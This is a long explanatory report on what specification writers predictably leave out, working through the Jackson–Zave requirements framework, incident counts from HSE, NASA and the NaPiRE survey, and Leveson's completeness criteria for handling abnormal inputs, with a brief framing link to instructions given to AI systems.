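# What Specification Writers Predictably Leave Out, and Whether AI Systems Can Use the Pattern

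## Requirements, specifications and what it means to leave something out

Requirements engineering is the branch of systems and software engineering concerned with finding out what people want from a system and writing it down for those who will build it. A requirement is a condition in the world that the people commissioning the system want to hold. A specification is a written statement of how the system itself must behave. Specification writers leave out some of what people want because they forget it, take it for granted or never learn of it, so builders can deliver a system that meets its specification and still fails the people who ordered it. Engineers have recorded such failures for decades in incident reports, accident investigations and defect logs. That record may also be useful for AI systems, because an instruction to an AI system is in effect a very short specification, and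 the system has to work out what the person wanted but did not write.

### An alarm that met its specification

Trevor Kletz's *What Went Wrong?* (2009), a collection of case histories from process plants, describes in its chapter *Control* a plant whose water supply normally had enough pressure for firefighting. If the pressure fell, a low-pressure alarm sounded and the plant made an alternative supply available. Someone shut the supply off from the line by mistake, but the water already in the line stayed under pressure, so the alarm did not sound. The designers wanted to know when the supply was unavailable, but they had specified an alarm that detected only low pressure.

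No component broke. Kletz opens the chapter with a sentence from the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace-safety regulator, that names inadequate specification as the main cause of control system failure. The next section covers the regulator's count of control-system incidents.

### How the three descriptions fit together

Pamela Zave, a computer scientist, recalls that she and her colleague Michael Jackson felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood some basic matters, including what it means to refine a requirement. Their answer eventually became "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). It starts by distinguishing the machine, which the developers build, from the environment, the part of the world where they install it. In *The meaning of requirements* (1997), Jackson places requirements entirely in the environment. For example,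 the buyer of a lift wants the car to come when a passenger presses the button, and doesn't care what is in the controller's memory.

A machine can sense and control only a small part of its environment. Jackson confines a specification to that shared part, such as button presses, sensor readings and motor switches. Environment assumptions are needed to connect the specification to the wider conditions that people care about. These are statements that must be true of the world outside the system whatever the machine does. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a list of course definitions drawn from the 1997 paper, uses grammatical mood to distinguish assumptions from requirements and specifications. Requirements and specifications are optative because they express a wish, while assumptions are indicative because they express a supposed fact.

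With E for the environment assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirements, the relation is:

E, S ⊢ R

The symbol means that a reader can deduce what is on its right from what is on its left. Jackson insists that the deduction must need no further knowledge of the environment, so any extra fact it relies on belongs in E. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* calls such a deduction a satisfaction argument and adds that all the statements must be consistent with one another. This condition makes sense because contradictory premises would prove anything.

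Jackson's lift controller shows how much a specification depends on its assumptions. The controller can switch a motor and read sensors, but it cannot set the car's position directly. The example takes as given that the sensor at a floor is on while the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below the floor to 0.25 inches above it, and that a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. A controller that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on therefore stops the car 0.25 inches below the floor. If wear in the machinery made the car travel 12 inches instead, the same controller would still obey its specification exactly, but it would stop the car almost four inches too high.

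Kletz's alarm fits the same form:

- R: if the supply is unavailable, the alarm sounds.
- S: if the pressure at the gauge is low, the alarm sounds.
- E: if the supply is unavailable, the pressure at the gauge is low.

E and S together give R in two steps. E is false when someone isolates the supply and the line stays full.

The plant's real purpose was to have water for fighting fires, and the alarm serves that purpose only if several kinds of further assumption hold. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes domain properties, which hold by natural law, from domain hypotheses, which usually hold but might not, and from expectations, which prescribe how people or devices outside the machine should behave. One domain property here is that water in a sealed pipe can keep its pressure. One hypothesis is that a lost supply shows up as a falling gauge. Two expectations are that somebody who hears the alarm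 will bring in the alternative supply and that nobody will isolate the supply by mistake.

### Where a gap can sit

In Kletz's plant, the error was in E. The designers relied, knowingly or not, on pressure falling whenever the supply failed. Their deduction was valid, but that premise was false. Van Lamsweerde gives two similar cases. The first is a serious incident involving an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw on a rainy day. The cause may have been an implicit belief that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway, which is false when a plane aquaplanes, sliding on a film of water. The second is a worked example of a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator. Starting the air conditioner also raises the engine speed, so on a hot day the handbrake comes off even though the driver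 doesn't want to move.

A gap among the requirements is harder to see. Suppose the plant's only listed requirement had been that the alarm sounds when pressure at the gauge is low. The specification would have guaranteed that requirement, and a reviewer who checked the deduction would have passed it. Checking E and S against R cannot reveal a wish that nobody recorded in R. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, therefore distinguishes verification from validation. Verification means checking whether the program satisfies the specification, and whether the specification satisfies the stated requirements given the stated facts about the environment. Validation means checking whether the analysts discovered all the relevant requirements and facts. His example is a door that opens with a password. If people share their passwords, security can fail even though the software works exactly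 as specified. The same system might work well in an office but fail entirely in a care home where residents cannot remember passwords and so tell them to each other.

The gap can also be in S. The plant's designers might have recorded that they wanted to know when the supply was unavailable and that isolating the line can trap pressure, but written no clause for an isolated line. The deduction then fails, and a careful reader can find the break from the documents alone. Adding a clause may not be enough to fix it, because with one pressure gauge, a live supply and trapped pressure can give the same reading. The plant would then need another instrument, perhaps a switch on the isolation valve. Jackson illustrates this limit with an imaginary customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Conventional lift equipment cannot tell one passenger from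 another, so no controller connected to it could satisfy the customer.

From here on, an omission means a condition that people wanted but the specification does not mention. All three gaps produce one, since in each version of the story the alarm's specification does not mention an isolated line that is still under pressure. Which gap an analyst blames depends partly on how the analyst chooses to describe it. One engineer could classify Kletz's case as a false assumption about pressure and another as a missing clause about the valve, and both would be right. Statistics that sort omissions by location therefore depend partly on how analysts describe each case.

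### Whether a writer can check that nothing is missing

A writer generally cannot know that a specification is complete. Jackson points out that any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions, because the environment is part of the physical world. Meyer (2019), in *Are my requirements complete?*, describes a regress. To know that a specification is complete, the writer would need a fuller description of everything people want and everything the environment imposes, and would then have to ask whether that description is complete.

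Narrower tests do exist. An IEEE standard of 1998 on writing requirements gives three criteria of completeness. Meyer dismisses the first, that the document include all requirements, as a tautology, and finds the second, which concerns numbering and cross-references, merely bureaucratic. He takes the third seriously: the document should define the software's response to every realizable class of input in every realizable class of situation. He connects it to an idea that John Guttag and Jim Horning published in 1978, sufficient completeness. His illustration is a point on a line, which one can create at the origin, move by some distance, and ask for its coordinate x. Two rules govern it:

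x(new) = 0

x(move(p, m)) = x(p) + m

Every properly formed question about a coordinate now has an answer, because each use of the second rule removes one move until only the new point at the origin remains. Without the second rule, the coordinate of a moved point has no defined value. A reader can find that gap without knowing what the points are for. No automatic procedure can determine for every specification whether it is sufficiently complete, but Meyer reports that proving it for a particular specification is usually not too hard.

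For ordinary requirements, Meyer recommends filling in, as far as possible, a matrix showing how every command affects everything an observer can ask about the system. The matrix for the fire-water alarm would be small, showing how events such as a fall in pressure, a rise in pressure and a reset affect whether the alarm is sounding. The designers could have filled every cell and still had their accident, because the isolation valve has no connection to the alarm and so has no row. Meyer notes that this kind of completeness applies to the system, and that how well the system serves its goals within its environment is a separate matter.

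### Wrong values, ambiguity and deliberate silence

Omission is one of several kinds of defect in a specification. In *The seven sins of a specifier*, Meyer (1985) used "silence" for a feature of the problem that no element of the text covers. He distinguished it from ambiguity, where the text allows at least two readings of a feature, and from contradiction, where two elements define a feature in incompatible ways.

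If the alarm's designers had set it to sound at a pressure well below what the hoses needed, the specification would have covered the right condition but given it a wrong value. If they had written "pressure" without settling whether they meant pressure in a standing line or pressure with a hydrant open, the specification would have been ambiguous. Under the second reading, the trapped water would have been detected, because its pressure would collapse once water began to flow. Instead, the designers left out the isolated line. *The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It*, a set of lecture slides, classifies failures in a similar way. Sometimes the requirements call for the erroneous behaviour because their writers misunderstood or misstated the situation, and sometimes they do not mention the situation, so the system does something nobody planned.

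Some omissions are deliberate, and these are often good practice. *Designing Specifications* (2015), an MIT course reading on software construction, specifies a search function that takes a list and a value occurring in it, and returns any one position where the value occurs. Programs that search from the front or from the back both satisfy this specification, which the reading calls underdetermined. It also gives an example of accidental omission, a function described only as opening a file with a given name. The description leaves out whether the function opens the file for reading or for writing, and whether the file must already exist.

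The two omissions look alike on the page. They differ in whether the people who wanted the system would accept every behaviour that the text permits. The plant's managers would presumably have accepted a bell or a siren, but not an alarm that ignored an isolated supply. A reader of the specification who knew nothing about fires or pipes could not have told which of these gaps mattered.

### How omissions come to light

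People discover omissions by inspecting documents, testing, using the system and investigating accidents, and each route finds a different sample. Walia and Carver (2009), in *A systematic literature review to identify and classify software requirement errors*, distinguish an error (a misconception in someone's mind) from a fault (its trace in a document or program) and a failure (a departure of the running system from what users require). Some faults never cause a failure. Inspectors miss some faults, which then pass into later phases. Many inspection techniques are based on classifications of past faults, so inspectors are probably best at finding gaps that resemble those already on their lists. Testers who derive their tests from the specification will seldom try a situation that it leaves out. For example, a tester at Kletz's plant who bled off the pressure and heard the alarm would have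 recorded a pass. Ordinary operation exposes the omissions that matter in common conditions. Accident investigators see the omissions that did serious harm, often in rare conditions, and see them in far more detail than anyone else. Walia and Carver do not measure these differences, which follow from how each route works, but they are reason enough to distrust any figure for how common a kind of omission is until one knows which route produced it.

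### Four kinds of omission

The evidence on what writers leave out sorts into four kinds. The grouping is this report's own and follows no published taxonomy.

The first kind of omission is the response to abnormal inputs and component faults, such as a stuck gauge, a broken wire or a reading that no real pipe could produce. The second is facts about the outside world on which the system depends, such as how water behaves in a closed line. The third involves states and interactions. A writer who pictures the plant running steadily may not specify what the alarm should do while the line is filling for the first time, or while the plant is switching to the alternative supply. The fourth covers what operators will do by mistake or out of habit, and prohibitions that nobody thought worth writing down. For example, a routine test of the alarm must not leave the fire main empty.

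The kinds overlap, and Kletz's alarm falls under at least three of them. Trapped pressure is a fact about the outside world, the designers did not provide for the line's "isolated but full" state, and the incident began when someone shut off the wrong supply.

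## How many failures trace to something left out

Three counts help show how often an omission lies behind a failure. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorted 34 incidents involving industrial control systems by cause. A NASA group sorted 55 software incidents, most of them in aerospace, and researchers asked 228 organisations which requirements problems were most critical for them. The main figures are 44%, 40% and 48%, respectively. They measure different things, because each group asked a different question about a different set of cases.

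### HSE's 34 control-system incidents

HSE's count is the oldest. The second edition of the booklet, HSE's *Out of control* (2003), has updated references but keeps the incident analysis of the 1995 edition, so the figures describe equipment that is now more than thirty years old. The booklet describes 12 incidents in detail and summarises another 22. The 12 include a fatal crushing, an amputation, gas releases, an acid spillage and the listing of a drilling rig. HSE assigned each incident a primary cause according to the phase of the system's life in which things went wrong. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), a news item for facilities managers, gives the shares:

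| Phase of the primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

The counts in the right-hand column are derived from the percentages, since no other whole numbers out of 34 fit them. Specification is twice as large as the next class but accounts for fewer than half of the incidents. Some retellings make it a majority, such as ProcessOnline's *How functional safety helps to save lives*, which gives 37 incidents and puts inadequate specification above 60%. That percentage may come from adding design to specification, which makes 59%. *Design and implementation of safety systems* (Hodgins, 2024) gives that sum as the share of root causes already present when a plant first starts up.

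It is harder to say how many of the 15 specification failures were omissions. Hodgins, who trains customers for an instrument maker, reproduces HSE's classification scheme, which divides specification into functional requirements (what the safety system must do) and safety integrity requirements (how dependably it must do it). A plant that specified the right emergency shutdown but never stated how reliable it had to be would fall under the second category. That is also an omission, but a different kind from failing to mention an isolated water line.

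Neither part separates things left out from things stated wrongly, and a case from the booklet shows why doing so is difficult. *Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications* (Wilson and Black, 1997) describes a chemical plant where a computer controlled a batch reactor. The program responded to any fault in the plant by leaving every controlled variable as it was and sounding an alarm. It also had to increase the cooling water flow to a condenser as soon as the catalyst had gone into the reactor. When a fault arose just after the catalyst went in, the computer left the cooling water flow unchanged, the reactor overheated, and the relief valve discharged the contents to the atmosphere.

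One reader could say that the specification omitted the case of a fault during the catalyst step, and another that its rule covered every fault but prescribed the wrong response. Wilson and Black also raise the possibility that the plant's hazard analysts made wrong assumptions about how the programmer would interpret the design, which would bring the case closer to ambiguity. HSE's category includes all three kinds of failure, so omissions could account for well under 44% of the 34 incidents.

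It could also be higher, because failures in the other classes can involve omissions. Wilson and Black write that modifications are the second most common cause of failure in protection systems, usually because someone made the change without considering its full safety implications. An engineer who alters a working system without asking what else depended on the old behaviour has left something out, but HSE's scheme classifies the resulting failure as a change after commissioning.

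The sample is also small. Even if the 34 incidents were a random draw from all control-system incidents, a 95% confidence interval around 15 out of 34 would run from about 29% to 61%. But HSE says it produced the booklet to raise awareness through case studies in which obvious defects could have been prevented, so the collection probably over-represents failures with a clear and avoidable cause.

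### NASA's 55 software incidents

The NASA count has a broader scope and a more explicit test for inclusion. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023. Two NASA teams worked for two years to find every credibly documented case in which software behaved unexpectedly and different software might, in hindsight, have changed the outcome. Spacecraft account for 31 of the incidents and launch vehicles for eight. The rest involve aircraft, missiles, medical devices and commercial services. Operators lost the vehicle or the mission in 19 cases, people died in seven, and 12 were close calls.

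For each incident, the teams asked whether adding some code could have prevented the problem. They answered yes for 22 of the 55, which gives the 40%. They also asked whether the project could reasonably have known about the problem in advance. For nine incidents (16%) they answered no, and Prokop calls these "unknown-unknowns". In a separate classification by where in the software the error first appeared, eight incidents (15%) fell under unexpected sensor input.

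The 22 cases of missing code include all nine unknown-unknowns and seven of the eight sensor cases. Removing the unknown-unknowns leaves 13 incidents, or 24%, in which the teams judged both that code was missing and that the project could have seen the need for it. That 24% is arguably the more relevant figure for someone hoping to catch omissions in advance.

Even that depends on a debatable judgment about what counts as unknown. The teams coded the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, as an unknown-unknown involving a faulty sensor. Their table also includes a 2008 Qantas flight in which spikes in sensor data made the autopilot pitch an Airbus down, injuring people on board. The aircraft and software were different, but the general possibility that software would act on a bad reading was already known by 2018.

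Prokop's table also shows that software lacking code for a situation usually keeps running and produces wrong output. This happened in 18 of the 22 cases, while in the other four the software stopped or produced no output.

### How the coding drives the 40%

The question about adding code leaves room for interpretation. The table lists Ariane 5, the European rocket lost on its maiden flight in 1996, as an unprotected overflow during a number conversion. The teams classified it as a computer-science or programming error and answered no to the question about missing code. But protecting the conversion would have meant adding code, so the answer to the question as worded seems to be yes. Changing that answer raises the share from 40% to 42%.

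The classification of the Soviet probe Phobos-1, like that of Ariane 5, is doubtful. The table attributes the probe's loss in 1988 to an erroneous command that nothing had checked, but does not count it as missing code, even though a routine for checking commands would have been extra code. The table counts a 2020 outage at Amazon Web Services as both missing code and a computer-science error, so the teams did not treat the two as alternatives. Each incident changes the share by nearly two percentage points. Applying the missing-code question literally could push the share well above half, since some kind of check might have caught many of the wrong commands and data values that the table classifies elsewhere. Prokop describes the judgements as subjective and reports no test of whether a second team would have reached the same answers.

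Missing code is also different from a missing requirement. In 2007, F-22 fighters lost navigation and communication when they crossed the International Date Line. Prokop asks whether someone should have written a requirement that calculations allow for the date line, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the gap. She thinks project requirements are in practice far less detailed than they would need to be to prevent many of these errors. Her view suggests that ordinary specification practice would not have closed some of the 22 gaps behind the 40% figure, even on a careful project.

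The published figures also contain small inconsistencies. Traditional programming errors make up 16% of incidents in the abstract but 18% in the body, and the table supports 18%, with ten such incidents. An earlier version of the study, Prokop (2023), *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace*, covered 47 incidents. Its abstract gives 30% for missing code, but its body gives 36%, which matches the 17 incidents in its table.

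The rise from 36% to 40% came entirely from the choice of cases. Between the two versions, Prokop added eight incidents, five of which involved missing code, and changed none of the earlier answers about missing code. Most of the eight were recent space missions, including the Indian lunar lander Vikram, the Japanese lander Hakuto-R and a space tug, all lost in 2019 or 2023. The additions also lowered the share of unknown-unknowns, from nine in 47 to nine in 55.

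### What 228 organisations reported

The third count comes from Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering, or NaPiRE, an international family of surveys that began in 2012. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) analyses the 2014–15 round, in which 354 organisations in ten countries started the questionnaire and 228 finished it. The researchers invited one person from each company, or from each business unit of a large one. Each respondent chose the five most critical problems in their own experience from a fixed list of 21.

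"Incomplete and/or hidden requirements" came first. 109 respondents, or 48%, chose it as one of their five problems, twice the roughly 24% that each problem would have received if everyone had picked at random. Communication flaws between the project team and the customer followed with 41%. Requirements too abstract to pin down were a separate item, with 33%. Because NaPiRE counted vague requirements separately, its top item is closer to omission than HSE's specification class is.

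The survey's figure measures how prominent a problem is in the minds of people who work on projects. A problem can be prominent because it is frequent, expensive, or a convenient explanation for a late delivery. Nobody compared the respondents' documents with what their customers turned out to want, so the survey did not measure how many requirements were missing. The items also overlap. A customer's need that never reached the developers is a hidden requirement, but a respondent could just as easily classify it as a communication flaw or weak access to customer needs. Méndez Fernández and colleagues found that respondents offered some of the listed problems as causes of others.

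Respondents to the same survey could also say which of their critical problems had been a major cause of project failure, a question closer to those that HSE and NASA asked. Only 43 of the 228 (19%) named incomplete or hidden requirements, less than half the earlier 48%. About as many named communication flaws with the customer (45) and moving targets, meaning changing goals or requirements (39).

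The answers also vary by company size and country. Among small companies using agile methods, which develop software in short cycles with frequent customer feedback, 18 of 30 chose the item, compared with nine of 22 medium-sized agile companies. *Preventing Incomplete/Hidden Requirements* (Kalinowski, Felderer and colleagues, 2016) reports that nine of 14 (64%) chose it in Austria. *Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data* (2017) reports 31 of 74 (42%) in Brazil, the same number that chose underspecified requirements.

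Part of the gap between the two countries may come from recruitment. Kalinowski and colleagues explain that the Austrian organisers invited 25 selected experts in requirements and software quality, whose job is to notice gaps in requirements. The Brazilian organisers sent 334 invitations, most of them to organisations that had passed an assessment of their software processes. Of the 71 Brazilian respondents who gave a usable answer about their job role, 32 were project managers and two were requirements engineers. Since Brazil supplied almost a third of the sample, a different mix of countries would have produced a different overall figure. The item's rank was steadier than its share. It ranked in the top three in all six combinations of company size and development method that Méndez Fernández and colleagues examined, although one of those groups had only four members.

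### Later rounds and newer counts

A third NaPiRE round in 2018 reached 42 countries, according to *Technical Debt and Waste in Non-Functional Requirements Documentation* (2019). It had 488 participants, but its results cannot simply update the 48%. In *Data-driven Risk Management for Requirements Engineering*, Wiesweg, Vogelsang and Mendez (2020) wanted to pool the 2014 and 2018 rounds to train statistical models that predict requirements problems. They could not, because the organisers had revised the questionnaire, which now listed 20 problems instead of 21, and had coded the free-text answers differently. Wiesweg and colleagues trained separate models on each round instead. A rise or fall between the rounds could therefore reflect the new wording as much as any change in practice.

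*Req-Space* (2026), a study of visual tools for reviewing requirements, still cites the older round of 228 companies as evidence of recurring problems. It also cites a 2018 survey by the Project Management Institute, a professional association, and treats both surveys as signs of practical concern. The 2018 survey covered many industries besides software. Respondents could name up to three primary causes of project failure in their organisations, and 35% included inaccurate requirements gathering. "Inaccurate" covers wrong requirements as well as missing ones, so the 35% is no closer to a count of omissions than HSE's 44%.

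*Learning from Past Mistakes* (Goruslu, 2026) has a more promising design, which starts from routine defects. It used AI tools under human supervision to classify resolved defects at a large company that builds web-based systems for government, finance and healthcare. The method assigns each defect a type of failure and a human error that led to it, at any stage from requirements to deployment. It uses the record of how developers fixed the defect as well as the original complaint. Practitioners and independent reviewers judged the classifications accurate, a check that the NASA study lacks.

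Goruslu reports that this finer sorting showed errors concentrated in back-end and data-related work, a pattern that sorting by project phase would hide. The finding comes from one company where the author worked as a consultant, and it covers a different population of failures from NASA's. An issue tracker collects small faults that testers and users happen to report, most of which would never lead to an accident inquiry. Both counts could be right if omissions make up a smaller share of everyday defects than of disasters.

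### Cases that never reach the record

NASA's dataset includes only failures documented well enough to cite, which favours expensive missions run by public agencies. A payroll program that mishandles an unusual pension may have the same sort of gap as a lost spacecraft, but no board of inquiry will report on it. None of the three studies counts omissions that did no harm because the unmentioned situation never arose, or because a programmer or operator used good sense to fill the gap.

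Compilers of famous failures also select which cases to include. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) states its criteria for a list of costly software failures. The list consists mainly of cases that interest students, preferably recent ones, with a well-documented cost and an identified root cause. The accepted root causes are faulty code, poor operations, poor integration, excessive complexity and failure to follow coding standards, but not missing requirements. A tally of causes across the list would therefore show few omissions because of how the entries were chosen. The list suits its purpose in the classroom, but other compilers rarely state their criteria so plainly.

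Surveys also have a selection problem. *Challenges in Survey Research* (2019), which draws on the NaPiRE experience, discusses the limited means of judging whether a survey's sample is good. Nobody has a complete register of the world's software projects to compare with the 228 surveyed here. Companies that agree to describe their requirements problems may well be those that already think about them.

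Hindsight affects the incident counts most. Once investigators know that a rising pressure or a date line caused the trouble, they can easily write the missing clause, and its absence looks like a mistake. The original writers faced a vast number of possible situations and had no way to tell which one would matter. Prokop acknowledges that it is much easier to know what code to add after a mishap than before. The bias pushes the counts of omissions upward, because almost any failure can be described afterwards as the lack of some safeguard. It probably inflates NASA's share of missing code more than HSE's share of specification failures, since HSE had to choose one primary cause from five phases.

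### How far the three counts agree

Kletz's fire-water alarm, which did not sound because the isolated line was still under pressure, shows how differently the three methods would record a single omission. HSE would presumably classify it under specification. The answer to NASA's question about adding code might well be no, because the plant needed another instrument. NaPiRE would not record the incident separately, though a manager who remembered it might be influenced by it when choosing five problems.

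The percentages also have different bases. HSE assigned each incident one primary cause, so its shares add up to 100%. NASA's labels overlap, so an incident can count as both missing code and a programming error. NaPiRE gave each respondent five choices, so its shares add up to 500% if everyone uses all five. It is therefore meaningless to average 44%, 40% and 48%, or to quote them together as proof that omissions cause nearly half of all failures.

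The three studies' rough agreement on rank is better evidence. Specification was HSE's largest class, missing code was more than twice as common as programming errors in NASA's table, and NaPiRE's respondents chose incomplete or hidden requirements more often than any other problem. The studies also have mostly different weaknesses. A hindsight judgement by NASA engineers and a Brazilian project manager's list of grievances are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason, so it is reasonable to treat omission as a leading cause of failure in the kinds of project these groups studied. However, all three studies cover only omissions that came to light, and their agreement does not correct for this one shared bias.

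None of the three gives an omission rate, the share of wanted conditions of a given kind that specifiers fail to state. Calculating one requires a count of all the conditions of that kind that people wanted, including those the specifications stated correctly. HSE and NASA started from failures and NaPiRE from complaints, so none of them collected that count.

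## Abnormal inputs and component faults

Specification writers often describe how a system should handle good data but not bad data. A sensor reading can be out of range, late, missing, repeated or in conflict with another reading, and each case needs a specified response. Unexpected sensor input accounted for 15% of the incidents in NASA's table, and nearly all of these were failures in service. A study of spacecraft software found similar gaps during testing.

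### Errors found in testing Voyager and Galileo

Robyn Lutz, a computer scientist at Iowa State University and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, published *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* in 1993. She examined 387 software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. According to a summary by the blogger acolyer, 87 of the errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were safety-related, meaning they had potentially significant or catastrophic effects. These 209 errors made up 54% of the total.

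Lutz traced errors back from the program fault, which is the documented mistake in the software, to the human error that led to it, and then to the flaw in the development process that made the human error likely. Suppose a program acts on a temperature of zero from a sensor that has lost power. The program fault is a missing check on the reading. The human error is the programmer's belief that the sensor always sends real temperatures. The process flaw is that the hardware team knew otherwise and never wrote it down.

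She sorted the program faults into four types. Behavioural faults, where the software has a function but performs it wrongly, made up 52% of the safety-related faults on Voyager and 47% on Galileo. Operating faults are required operations that the software lacks, often reasonableness checks, which test whether incoming data are plausible before the program uses them. Conditional faults are nearly always wrong values for a condition or limit, and 73% of them were safety-related. Interface faults are incorrect interactions with other components.

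So in the programs themselves, wrong behaviour was about as common as the other three types combined. Omission looks more important among the human errors that led to the faults. The main human error behind behavioural, operating and conditional faults was failing to recognise or understand a requirement. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors in recognising requirements, which are a subset of the 209 errors. This suggests that some programs did the wrong thing because nobody had specified the right behaviour and the programmer had to guess.

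Interface faults, by contrast, came overwhelmingly from poor communication between development teams and others, often between software developers and systems engineers, and seldom from within a team, according to acolyer. Developers lacked documents on how the hardware behaved, so they worked from false assumptions. Lutz recommended that requirements explicitly call for "defensive design", including input checks, overflow protection, limits on signal saturation and a response to unexpected conditions. Without such a requirement, a programmer who adds a check must also decide what happens when it fails, and a tester has nothing to compare the result with.

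The percentages come from two old projects and from errors that tests happened to expose, so they don't reliably indicate how often other teams leave out a check. They do show that engineers on carefully tested spacecraft repeatedly left out such checks.

### Rules for covering every input

Around the same time, *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems* (Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, 1991) set out what a specification should contain about its inputs. It defined 26 criteria for finding errors in a specification from the software's externally visible behaviour alone. Leveson (2000), in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, puts the later total at about 60, with many of the additions covering how people interact with computers.

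The criteria treat the software as a state machine. At any moment it is in one of a finite number of states, and it moves from one to another when an input meets a stated condition, sometimes producing an output as it does so. Leveson gives three rules for robustness, by which she means that the system detects and responds properly to violations of its assumptions about the environment:

1. Every state has a defined behaviour for every possible input.
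2. In every state, the conditions for leaving it, joined by "or", are always true.
3. Every state has a defined behaviour for when no input arrives within a given time.

The second rule is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a program does one thing when an altitude reading *a* is below 2,000 feet and another when it is above 2,000 feet. The two conditions joined are

(a < 2000) or (a > 2000)

which is false when the reading is exactly 2,000. Changing the second condition to a ≥ 2000 closes that gap. But now suppose the altimeter can also mark its reading as invalid, and that both conditions apply only to valid readings. With *v* for "the reading is valid", the conditions become

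(v and a < 2000) or (v and a ≥ 2000)

which simplifies to *v*. It is false whenever the reading is invalid, so the specification needs a third branch. Neither branch helps if the altimeter sends nothing, which is why the third rule is separate.

This is close to the one completeness test from the IEEE standard that Meyer took seriously, which requires a specification to define a response to every class of input in every class of situation. Jaffe and Leveson's group added a list of the classes, including those that involve time. Lutz later rewrote the criteria as 16 plain-English questions, which circulate as Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues' *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*.

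### What a one-line requirement leaves out

Leveson's worked example is a switch that turns on a device when an aircraft descends through 2,000 feet. A hurried writer might specify in one line that the device turns on when the altimeter reads below 2,000 feet. Applying the checklist to this single input shows how much that line omits.

The first question is whether the specification gives a response to out-of-range values. Leveson's altimeter should send a whole number between −20 and 2,500 feet above the ground. (Her diagram of the same switch has −50 as the lower limit, a small example of a wrong value rather than an omission.) Her specification treats a reading that is too low or too high as the nearest limit. The altimeter also sends a status signal, which can mark the reading as a failure, as test data or as not computed. The one-line version omits all five of these cases.

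An input can also be abnormal because of its timing. A reading can arrive when it should not, for instance while the pilot has inhibited the switch, or it can be too old to use. Leveson lets the switch rely on a reading for two seconds, after which the value becomes "obsolete". She counts from when the message arrives, though, so even this careful specification, which handles missing messages, would treat a message that spent five seconds in transit as fresh.

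The eighth case is a missing input. If the switch receives no signal from any altimeter for two seconds, Leveson's specification changes the altitude to "unknown". The checklist breaks this case down further, because a timeout needs a length, a start time and a latency, the point after which a new reading can no longer change the output.

A specification also has to cover overload. Leveson expects one message a second on average and at least 100 milliseconds between messages. A faulty altimeter could send thousands, so the writer has to decide whether the switch should drop them, store them or report a fault. The switch might also send commands faster than the device can take them.

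The twelfth omission is how to handle repeated and contradictory readings. An aircraft flying level at 1,500 feet keeps producing readings below the 2,000-foot threshold, and under the one-line version each reading turns the device on again. Leveson's switch sends the command only if the device is not already on and the previous altitude was at or above the threshold. Her aircraft also has three altimeters, which may disagree. The switch treats the aircraft as below the threshold if at least one valid reading is.

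The first robustness rule requires a response in every state, which multiplies these cases. Leveson gives the device four possible statuses (on, off, unknown and fault-detected), so the twelve cases become 48 combinations. Another analyst might count more or fewer cases. Many of the combinations can share a response, but the writer of the one-line requirement has not decided which ones.

The device itself can fail too. In Leveson's specification, the device confirms the switch's command by sending back a signal that it is on. If the signal does not arrive in time, the recorded status changes to fault-detected. Her form for describing an output also has a space for whatever reverses it. For this device, she wrote that some other component turns it off, and added "Do not know which ones." The form made this gap visible because the writer must fill in each item or mark it as not applicable,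 so that later engineers can tell a deliberate gap from one that nobody noticed.

Leveson reports that engineers used the criteria on radar systems and on the Japanese module of the space station, and found them very useful but awkward as a checklist. In *Safety Analysis of Requirements for a Product Family*, Lutz, Helmer and colleagues extended one such list for cockpit displays.

### Whether anyone could list every fault

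One objection is that engineers cannot foresee everything that might go wrong. An altimeter may stop sending readings because a cable has worn through, a power supply has failed, or a technician has left a connector loose, and any list of such causes will be incomplete.

The criteria don't need a list of causes, because they classify what reaches the software. With all of these faults, the switch receives no message, so a rule for what to do after two seconds without one covers both the cable fault and any cause nobody imagined. The number of causes is unlimited, but a reading can only be inside or outside its range, and on time, early, late or absent.

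Some evidence for this funnelling comes from a very different kind of software. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied five widely used systems that store or process data across many computers. They randomly sampled 198 serious user-reported failures dating from 2010 onwards, and two people investigated each one separately before agreeing on an account of it. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access. The original faults included broken hardware, wrong settings and bugs, but in 92% of the catastrophic failures the fault first showed up as an explicit, non-fatal error signal inside the software, which the program then handled wrongly.

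Yuan and colleagues studied code and did not compare the programs with any specification, so their 92% is not a share of omitted requirements. It also doesn't mean that most error handling is bad, because errors that programs handled correctly never became failures for the researchers to study. Of the 48 catastrophic failures, 21 came from one system, the database HBase. The study does support the idea that a few recognisable signals can represent many causes.

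### Responses that nobody thought through

The same study shows a weakness in the criteria. In all but one case, the programmers had anticipated that an error could occur and their code checked for it. Yuan and colleagues attribute this partly to Java, the language of four of the five systems, whose compiler rejects programs that fail to catch certain errors. But a compiler can only check that some response exists. In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, the response was to ignore the error or to log it and carry on. In another 8%, the code grouped many kinds of error together and shut down the whole system for any of them. One handler that contained little more than a "TODO" comment took down a cluster of 4,000 machines.

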